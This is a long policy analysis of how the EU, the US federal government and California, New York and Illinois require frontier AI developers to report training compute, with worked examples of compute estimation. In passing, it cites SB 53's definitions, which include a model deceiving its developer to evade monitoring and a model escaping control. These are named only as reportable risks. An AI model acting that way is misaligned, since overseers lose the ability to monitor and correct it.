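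Article 52 does not explain how the Commission would become aware of such a model. Public estimates can put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it, as Epoch AI's method did with Qwen-2.5 72B, so they are a weak basis for a decision in those cases. The Commission can also demand documents from providers, a power it first used in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

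The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. The provider has broken no rule, so its duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it needs new and detailed reasons. This power partly answers the objection that a compute threshold misses dangerous small models, but the Commission can use it only after someone notices the model.

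### Timetable and fines

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected companies to notify it within two weeks if they were then training, or planning to train, a model above the threshold for the European market. The Commission had no power to fine anyone for the first year. In March 2026 the news service MLex reported that, according to an AI Office official, some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026). The official was speaking about the rules for general-purpose models as a whole, so the remark doesn't show that anyone had failed to notify.

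The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A week earlier the EU had brought in the Digital Omnibus, a law that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, but not its duties for general-purpose models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives August 2025 as the date for the general-purpose duties and August 2026 as the date for the fines.

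Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3's training compute is far above the threshold, for example, but if xAI was offering the model in Europe soon after its release in February 2025, the company still has about eight months to comply.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The imaginary developer, with sales of $100 million, could pay at most €15 million, which is a few per cent of what it spends on chips in a year.

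To fine a provider, the Commission has to show that it acted intentionally or negligently. This could include a company that never estimated its compute or stopped monitoring it, as well as one that hid a figure it knew. Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request is a separate ground for a fine. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted when setting the amount, so a late notice should lead to a smaller fine than no notice. The provider has a right to respond before the Commission imposes a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw its model from the EU market, which could cost a large company more than the fine.

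### No public list of models

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of December 2026 there is no sign of such a list, or of any count of the notices received, so outsiders can't judge how well companies are complying. If they had the list, they could compare it with Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP and ask about the differences. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* in April 2026 that tens more models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

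Outsiders can more easily check whether providers have published the training data summaries that the Act requires. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, reported finding 39 summaries and thought that another 20 models should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Nobody outside the Commission can make a similar count of notices about training compute.

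The Commission knows more than the public. It says that the AI Office has been receiving information from providers and discussing compliance with them since 2025, and that most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code of practice. But it still depends heavily on what those companies choose to tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify compute claims itself.

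## The United States: from reports on planned training to state transparency laws

The US government once asked companies for considerably more about their training plans than the little that the European Commission's notice contains. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their largest training runs, including planned ones. President Trump revoked it fifteen months later, before the department had finished a permanent rule. California and New York have since passed laws that use the order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Illinois has modelled a third law on theirs. But these laws mainly cover how companies manage dangerous models, and a developer can comply with California's without telling the state how much compute it used.

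### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information about whether American industry can supply the country's defence. The act allows the government to demand reports, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony.

The order's first group of duties fell on companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent" to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to report any training under way or planned, how they protected it from attack, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

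The second group of duties applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered clusters that were in one data centre, had fast links between their machines and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would need 100,000 of the imaginary developer's chips. At 35 per cent utilisation, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days, so the government would have known where the biggest runs could happen before they started.

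Clusters below the reporting threshold could also reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but more slowly. The imaginary developer's 35,000 chips are about a third of what the cluster threshold required, yet they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 95 days if all were used to train one model. In that case, the government would have had to rely on the company's own report about its training.

The order also required the department to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers, but not American ones, that used their machines to train a large enough model. A provider would have had less reason than its customer to understate the size of the training run.

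The department started collecting information before it had a permanent rule. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act, so outsiders cannot judge how much BIS learned.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the single survey with quarterly reports, and the Federal Register (2024) published the proposal for comment. The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone else in the United States.

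Each of them would have had to email BIS if they were conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS kept the threshold for a large cluster at 10²⁰ operations per second but dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, and raised the required speed of the links between them from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The April notice, for instance, would have had to include everything planned up to 15 October.

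Companies would have filed quarterly notices covering the next six months, so BIS would first have learned of a long-planned run between three and six months before it began. For example, if a company had decided in January to start a run on 1 September, the run would have appeared in its April notice.

BIS would have learned of late changes of plan less reliably. The imaginary developer's run exceeds the threshold only because of its ninety-day extension. If managers had approved the extension on 10 July, the company would have had to include it in the notice due on 15 July. If they had approved it on 20 July, the next notice would have been due on 15 October, about two days after the run passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a two-week deadline like the EU's, the company would have had to report the extension by 3 August.

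The first notice could be short, because BIS planned to reply with questions. The company had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and 7 days to clarify anything BIS still found unclear. BIS had to ask about the subjects in the order, including planned training, security and test results, and could add others related to safety or national security.

Under the proposed text, BIS could have asked companies for a compute estimate, the planned dates, the number of chips and the source of the training data, and it could have asked different companies different questions. The text did not prescribe a compute estimate in a fixed form, whereas the European Commission does. This flexibility would have suited training plans, which vary a good deal and change often, but the quality of the information would have depended on how well BIS chose its questions.

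For seven quarters after notifying BIS, a company that dropped back below the thresholds would have had to confirm in writing that it had nothing to report. To hide a new training run during that period, it would have had to lie in writing, whereas under the EU's rules a company below the threshold sends nothing. The BIS requirement would not have covered companies that had never notified, including new developers trying to avoid detection.

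BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks' work for one employee. BIS cited the count by Rahman and colleagues as evidence that the model threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use.

The legal basis affected how BIS explained the rule. BIS argued that military suppliers would need advanced models and that the government had to know how many companies could build them, how reliable the models were and how well developers protected them. The government might then decide to encourage more development, so even a report about a dangerous model could have led to an offer of support. The information would also have helped officials worried about safety, who had no other routine way to get it.

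BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. (The proposed rule had companies send their notices to an ordinary government email address.)

### What became of the rule

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than a month before the presidential election. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on taking office in January 2025. Another order that month, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new administration's policy, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them.

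The quarterly duty had never taken effect, so companies were not yet sending reports under it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced the Commerce Department's spring 2025 agenda, which still listed the proposed reporting rule at the "final rule stage". This is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish the rule, since the order that called for it was no longer in force. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal.

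### California's SB 53

California passed its own law, SB 53, in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much compute.

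Intended compute therefore counts, but only once training has begun. If the imaginary developer had planned a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the outset, it would have become a frontier developer when pre-training started on 1 May, not when managers approved the budget in January. In the original example, where managers extend the run late, it becomes one when they decide to continue in July, about three months before the run passes the threshold. If managers had privately meant to extend the run all along, the company would have been a frontier developer from May, although only its internal records would show this.

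A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces. It also describes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most companies already publish this information when they launch a product.

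Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also use their transparency reports to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

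A large developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it keeps outsiders and its own staff from stealing the parameters. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It can remove trade secrets and security details from the published version, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

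Developers send two kinds of document to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

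Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they report to the office. The summaries are confidential and exempt from disclosure under California's public records law. They partly address Kwon and Casper's worry that outsiders know almost nothing about models in internal use. If the imaginary developer had enough revenue to count as large, the state could learn something about its model in the autumn, when employees were using it but customers could not yet.

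### No compute figure and no training plan

SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state how much compute they used for training, whether they have started a run, how long it will last, or what they will train next. A developer's duties under the law depend on the 10²⁶ threshold, but each company does the calculation itself and keeps the result.

If a company publishes a framework for its frontier models, readers can infer that it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but not whether the total was 1.1 × 10²⁶ or 5 × 10²⁶. A company that publishes nothing may have stayed below the threshold or may have miscounted, and the state has no filed estimate to check.

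The law forbids a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. Neither rule applies to a statement that was reasonable at the time and that the company made in good faith.

These rules do not clearly cover a false compute figure. Suppose a company announces that a model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, when the true total was 1.1 × 10²⁶, and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could argue that the announcement misled people about how the company was managing that risk, because it implied that the duties for frontier models did not apply. The company could reply that it had only described the size of a training run. The Attorney General would have a stronger case if the company had used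 the figure to claim that its model was too small to be dangerous.

The civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. It is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The imaginary developer's sales of $100 million are too low for it to count as large. Once it extended its run, it would have to publish a transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act provides no civil penalty if it didn't, so the Attorney General would need to sue under another law. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the $610 million that the imaginary developer spends on chips in a year.

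### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that became law in March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The changes brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original act covered a model only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and that compute cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, the original test would have missed runs below about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and larger ones as chips became cheaper. The final act uses only California's compute threshold. IRMI's *The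 New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* notes that the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

New York adds something like a register. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. Large frontier developers must file disclosure statements with the office and contribute to the office's costs, according to a summary of the amending bill by BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service. WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) that registration would start in November 2026.

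New York officials could at least learn from a filed statement which companies consider themselves large frontier developers, instead of working it out from company websites. They would also have a named contact for questions. But being on the register shows only that a company has crossed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the act's title for the filing, "large frontier developer disclosure", refers to the developer, not to a training run. The register would also reveal little about a company's plans, because a company that registered for one model could make the next twice as large without its status changing.

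Summaries of the act differ on the maximum fines. BillTrack50 lists $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists $1 million per violation.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as closely modelled on the laws of California and New York. According to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, large frontier developers must have a disclosure statement on file by 1 January 2027.

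The statement goes to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that large developers must regularly send the agency summaries of their risk assessments for internal use. They must report critical safety incidents to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to Carahsoft, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

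Illinois's disclosure duty begins in January 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to comply with the rules on safety frameworks and outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm also argues that the three states have created a national standard in practice, because companies that build the most advanced models will offer them in all three. This is probably right for safety frameworks and incident reports, where one set of procedures can satisfy several states, but the states have not created a standard way to report training compute.

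### The voluntary federal approach

The federal government returned to the subject in June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order in a series on AI and cybersecurity. Much of the order is about defending government computers and fixing software flaws, but one part deals with new models before their release.

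The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", a definition that does not depend on training compute.

Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement under which a company can ask the government whether a model it is developing falls into the category. If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners may include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. The order states that none of this authorizes compulsory licensing or approval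 of new models.

The 2026 order gives the government better evidence about the danger it covers than a compute figure would, but the evidence comes later. The first contact may come when training is nearly over, whereas under the 2024 proposal BIS would have learned of a large run months before it began. The order also leaves out models whose main danger is biological.

Participation matters more than the quality of the tests. A company that expects an unwelcome result can decline to take part without explaining why. Companies still have some reasons to join, such as help with security and good relations with a large customer. These reasons are weakest for a company that wants to release a model quickly and suspects officials would ask it to wait.

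In September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. This accord is also voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court. An auditor could in principle check a company's compute records, depending on what the company hired it to examine.

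### Attempts to displace the state laws

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 the White House issued Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue, for example, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that federal law already overrides it. The order does not itself cancel any state law, so the task force has to win in court.

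The Justice Department has intervened in at least one case, a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms (Pillsbury, 2026). That law regulates how companies use AI to make decisions about people, so a ruling against it would not necessarily affect rules for companies that train frontier models.

Congress could displace the state laws more directly. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal system and temporarily override some state AI laws. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set a uniform national standard. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists the act's main requirements as published descriptions of models, risk management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Neither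 proposal appears to have become law by late 2026.

California's legislature planned for federal rules when it wrote SB 53. The act does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal standard is roughly as strict or stricter. Because that standard need not require companies to report anything to California, the state could lose incident reports it now receives, though companies would still have to publish their frameworks.

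### The regimes compared

The table compares the American schemes with the EU's. It omits the September accord because the accord is more about how companies control themselves than what they report about training.

| Regime | Trigger | Timing | Content | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of the company knowing, or being able to foresee, that the model will pass the threshold | Compute estimate and the method behind it | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
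| US proposed rule of 2024 (never in force) | Training run above 10²⁶ operations, or cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Current and planned runs and clusters, then answers to questions | Bureau of Industry and Security | None in the proposed section itself |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ operations, counting intended compute once training starts; more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report by release; internal-use summaries usually every three months; incidents within 15 days | Safety framework, transparency report, risk summaries and incidents; no compute figure or training plan | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
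| New York RAISE Act | Model above 10²⁶ operations with a link to New York | From January 2027 | Disclosure statement, safety framework and incidents | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations (summaries differ) |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, in a law modelled on California's | Disclosure statement from January 2027; incidents within 72 hours; framework from January 2028 | Disclosure statement, risk summaries, incidents and safety framework | The public, the state emergency agency and, for incidents, the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
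| US Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability, judged by classified tests | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Access to the model | Federal agencies | None, because participation is voluntary |

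## How the reported figure is calculated

Among the laws in force in December 2026, only the EU's AI Act clearly requires a company to calculate its training compute and send the figure to a regulator. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways to calculate it, one based on the chips and the other on the model's design. Both are simple multiplications, but near the threshold a small change in one input can decide whether the company has to notify the regulator. A company may also use another method if it is accurate enough.

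### Starting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, and H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second. U is the utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the company calculates the compute for each period and adds up the results.

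Suppose a company trains a model on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that most developers use for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is:

C = 5,000 × 5,184,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 = 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Chips that perform about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation would perform 9.7 × 10²⁴ at 38 per cent. Only the first total is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so two percentage points of utilisation decide whether the company has to notify the European Commission. Utilisation often varies by much more than that. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Over that range,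 the same chips would perform between 5.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days.

The company also has to choose the right utilisation figure. Monitoring software often shows the share of time a chip was busy, which can be close to 100 per cent while the chip calculates at less than half its peak speed. Peak speed also depends on the number format, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts operations equally in all formats, so a company that trained in 8 bits but entered the 16-bit speed would report about half the true total.

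The hardware method works for any training technique because it measures all of the chips' activity, whatever its purpose. This also makes it hard to exclude particular work from the total. According to Erben and colleagues, engineers can't measure the utilisation of each job separately when two jobs share a chip. The method also fails for chips that the company doesn't control, for example when it buys training data generated by another company's model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests estimating that compute from its market price. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, $500,000 worth of model output would represent very roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

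### Starting from the model

The architecture method multiplies the number of training steps by the number of operations in each. For many language models, this comes to approximately:

C = 6 × P × D

In the formula 6 × P × D, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counted each time the model trains on them. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are in the forward pass, when the model predicts the token. About four more are in the backward pass, when the training program works out how to correct each parameter.

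If the model in the 60-day run has 120 billion parameters and trains on 14.2 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.42 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is almost the same as the result of the hardware method at 40 per cent utilisation.

Utilisation doesn't appear in this formula. If the chips ran at only 38 per cent utilisation and the company still used all 14.2 trillion tokens, training would take 63 days and the total would stay at 1.02 × 10²⁵. The two-point difference in utilisation changes the total only if the company has fixed the dates of the run and will train on as much data as it can in that time. A company that has fixed the model's size and the amount of data can calculate the total before training starts.

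The formula also avoids counting recomputation, which the Commission excludes. To save memory, developers often delete a model's intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed. A company that repeats the whole forward pass performs eight operations per parameter and token, of which only six count. If the chips in the example ran at 40 per cent of peak speed while doing this, only three-quarters of their work, or 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would count, and the model would be below the threshold.

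The 6 × P × D formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the model. Such a model might have 600 billion parameters, use 40 billion of them for each token, and train on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if P counts all the parameters, which is far above the threshold, but 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below it, if P counts only the active ones, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

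Long texts cause a smaller error, because the simple formula leaves out the computation used to compare each token with those before it. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6 per cent more. A model that trained mainly on passages of 100,000 tokens or more would need the detailed count. The Commission considers the simple formula safe when a model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. This test is not much help, because a twelfth of even 131,000 tokens is only about 11,000, and practically every language model has more parameters than that.

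### When the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information to apply both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For a model near the threshold, one method could give 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 1.2 × 10²⁵.

Erben and colleagues would require companies to report both figures, so that a large gap alerts the regulator to a possible mistake. To combine the figures, they recommend the geometric mean in the main text of their study and the harmonic mean in the annex. In this example, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.95 × 10²⁴, just below it. The Commission asks for only one estimate, so a company with two results may not have to report the higher one.

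### The 30 per cent margin

The Commission requires an estimate that is, in the company's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The company must also document its assumptions and how uncertain they are. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, lists the 30 per cent margin among the changes in the final version.

If a company reports 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith, the margin is 2.7 × 10²⁴ either way, so the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. For any estimate between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and the threshold, the true total could be above the threshold. A company whose estimate is between the threshold and 1.4 × 10²⁵ may notify the Commission and later find that its model stayed below the threshold. For larger models, the margin doesn't affect the duty to notify. The imaginary developer's estimate of 5.4 × 10²⁵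 FLOP means a true total anywhere from 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 7.0 × 10²⁵, all above the threshold.

A company whose records show 1.02 × 10²⁵ after training has to notify, even if its earlier estimate was 9.0 × 10²⁴, because the margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10²⁵.

But the margin makes it harder to punish a company for failing to notify earlier, because a fine requires intent or negligence, and an estimate that turned out 30 per cent too low is not in itself evidence of either. The Commission would have to look at the assumptions behind the estimate. In the 60-day example, assuming 35 per cent utilisation gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company's last three runs on the same chips had achieved between 33 and 37 per cent, that was a careful estimate. If they had all achieved 45 per cent, the company should have expected 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and notified.

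The Commission sees these assumptions only if a company files a notice or the Commission asks for them. It could reduce this problem by asking companies to report any estimate above 7.7 × 10²⁴, the lowest good-faith estimate possible for a model that actually exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold. Companies would then file more notices, including some for models that never reach the threshold.

### What the EU counts

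Neither formula specifies which computations to include. According to recital 111 of the Act, the total covers the compute a developer uses before release to make the model more capable, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The European Commission derives from this a general rule that companies should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It also gives a list of examples, which it may change as technology develops.

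| Compute used for | Include? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes | It contributes to the model's capabilities |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes | The developer had to generate all the samples to find the good ones |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges or builds into this one | Yes | None stated |
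| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
| Testing the model, including red-teaming | No | It does not improve the model's capabilities |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No | It improves the model only through what people learn |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None stated |
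| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No | None stated |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None stated |

Including the compute used to generate synthetic data can greatly increase the reported figure. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from it took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute.

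The Joint Research Centre's experts would still leave out most synthetic data for language models, because a developer can reuse it to train other models and an auditor would struggle to tell which model generated it. The Centre says their work informed the guidelines (Joint Research Centre, 2025), but the Commission did not follow them on this point. It had little choice, because the recital explicitly names synthetic data.

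The Commission's distinction between discarded samples and failed experiments will be hard to apply. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If it keeps none, it can call the work a failed experiment and count nothing. Suppose a developer generates ten batches of data at 2 × 10²³ FLOP each, keeps a few samples from three batches and discards the other seven. It should include 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the ten batches were one project, but only 6 × 10²³ FLOP if they were ten separate experiments.

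The exclusion for public data has a similar weakness, because the guidelines don't restrict who generated the data or when it became public. A developer could publish its own synthetic data shortly before releasing the model and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total. Casper and colleagues see the same danger with other open resources and suggest still counting anything the developer released recently, for instance in the six months before it began work on the model.

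### Distillation and merged models

The exclusion of parent models' training compute may be the largest gap in the EU's rules. Suppose a company trains a parent model of 500 billion parameters with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training data. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the data takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on that data takes another 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model's official total is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the threshold, although much of its ability comes from a parent model far above the threshold. If the company never sells the parent model, it may not have to notify the Commission about that model either, unless the Commission decides that generating the data was essential to a product.

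Casper and colleagues argue that a count which ignores parent models may be of little use. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. That figure excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 partly learned. Casper and colleagues say the Commission's draft guidelines did count parent models, so the Commission seems to have changed its approach before publishing the final version.

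There are reasons to leave parent models out of the calculation. One parent can teach dozens of smaller models, and if its full training compute counted towards each of them, even a model small enough to run on a phone could pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues add that nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of the parent's compute a smaller model benefits from. But excluding all of that compute treats a model that learned almost everything from a parent the same as one that had no parent. The Commission can still designate the smaller model based on its capabilities, if it becomes aware of the model.

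The Commission is stricter about models that a developer combines. Suppose the company that claims its large run was six separate models of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each builds them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission adds up their compute and gets 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the six, because they argue that such a combination does not necessarily have new abilities. That gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no duty to notify. The Commission's rule is safer because companies could use the alternative to hide compute, as Erben and colleagues admit, though they had seen no evidence of this.

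Researchers also disagree about whether to count training that makes a model safer. Casper and colleagues would let companies leave out work that only reduces risks, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold does not discourage it. Erben and colleagues object that safety training often makes a model more capable as well. The Commission counts this training because it updates the model's parameters. For most models, including it barely changes the total because it uses so little compute. The Allen Institute for AI used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train its Tülu 3 405B model to prefer better answers, roughly 0.001 per cent of the compute used to train the original model.

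### California's shorter definition

California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Its definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation and contains no formula or margin of error.

A company could therefore get different totals for the same model in California and the EU. Suppose it uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, 5 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 8 × 10²⁴ to generate private training data. The EU total is 1.03 × 10²⁶. In California, the company could argue that generating data is not training, which leaves 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under the state's threshold of 10²⁶. The Attorney General could reply that the company generated the data only to train the model. Both readings are plausible, and the company does not have to tell the state which one it chose.

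The California Department of Technology could recommend a more detailed definition, but it would be more complicated, and the EU's longer list has also produced many borderline cases.

### Four explanations for the same error

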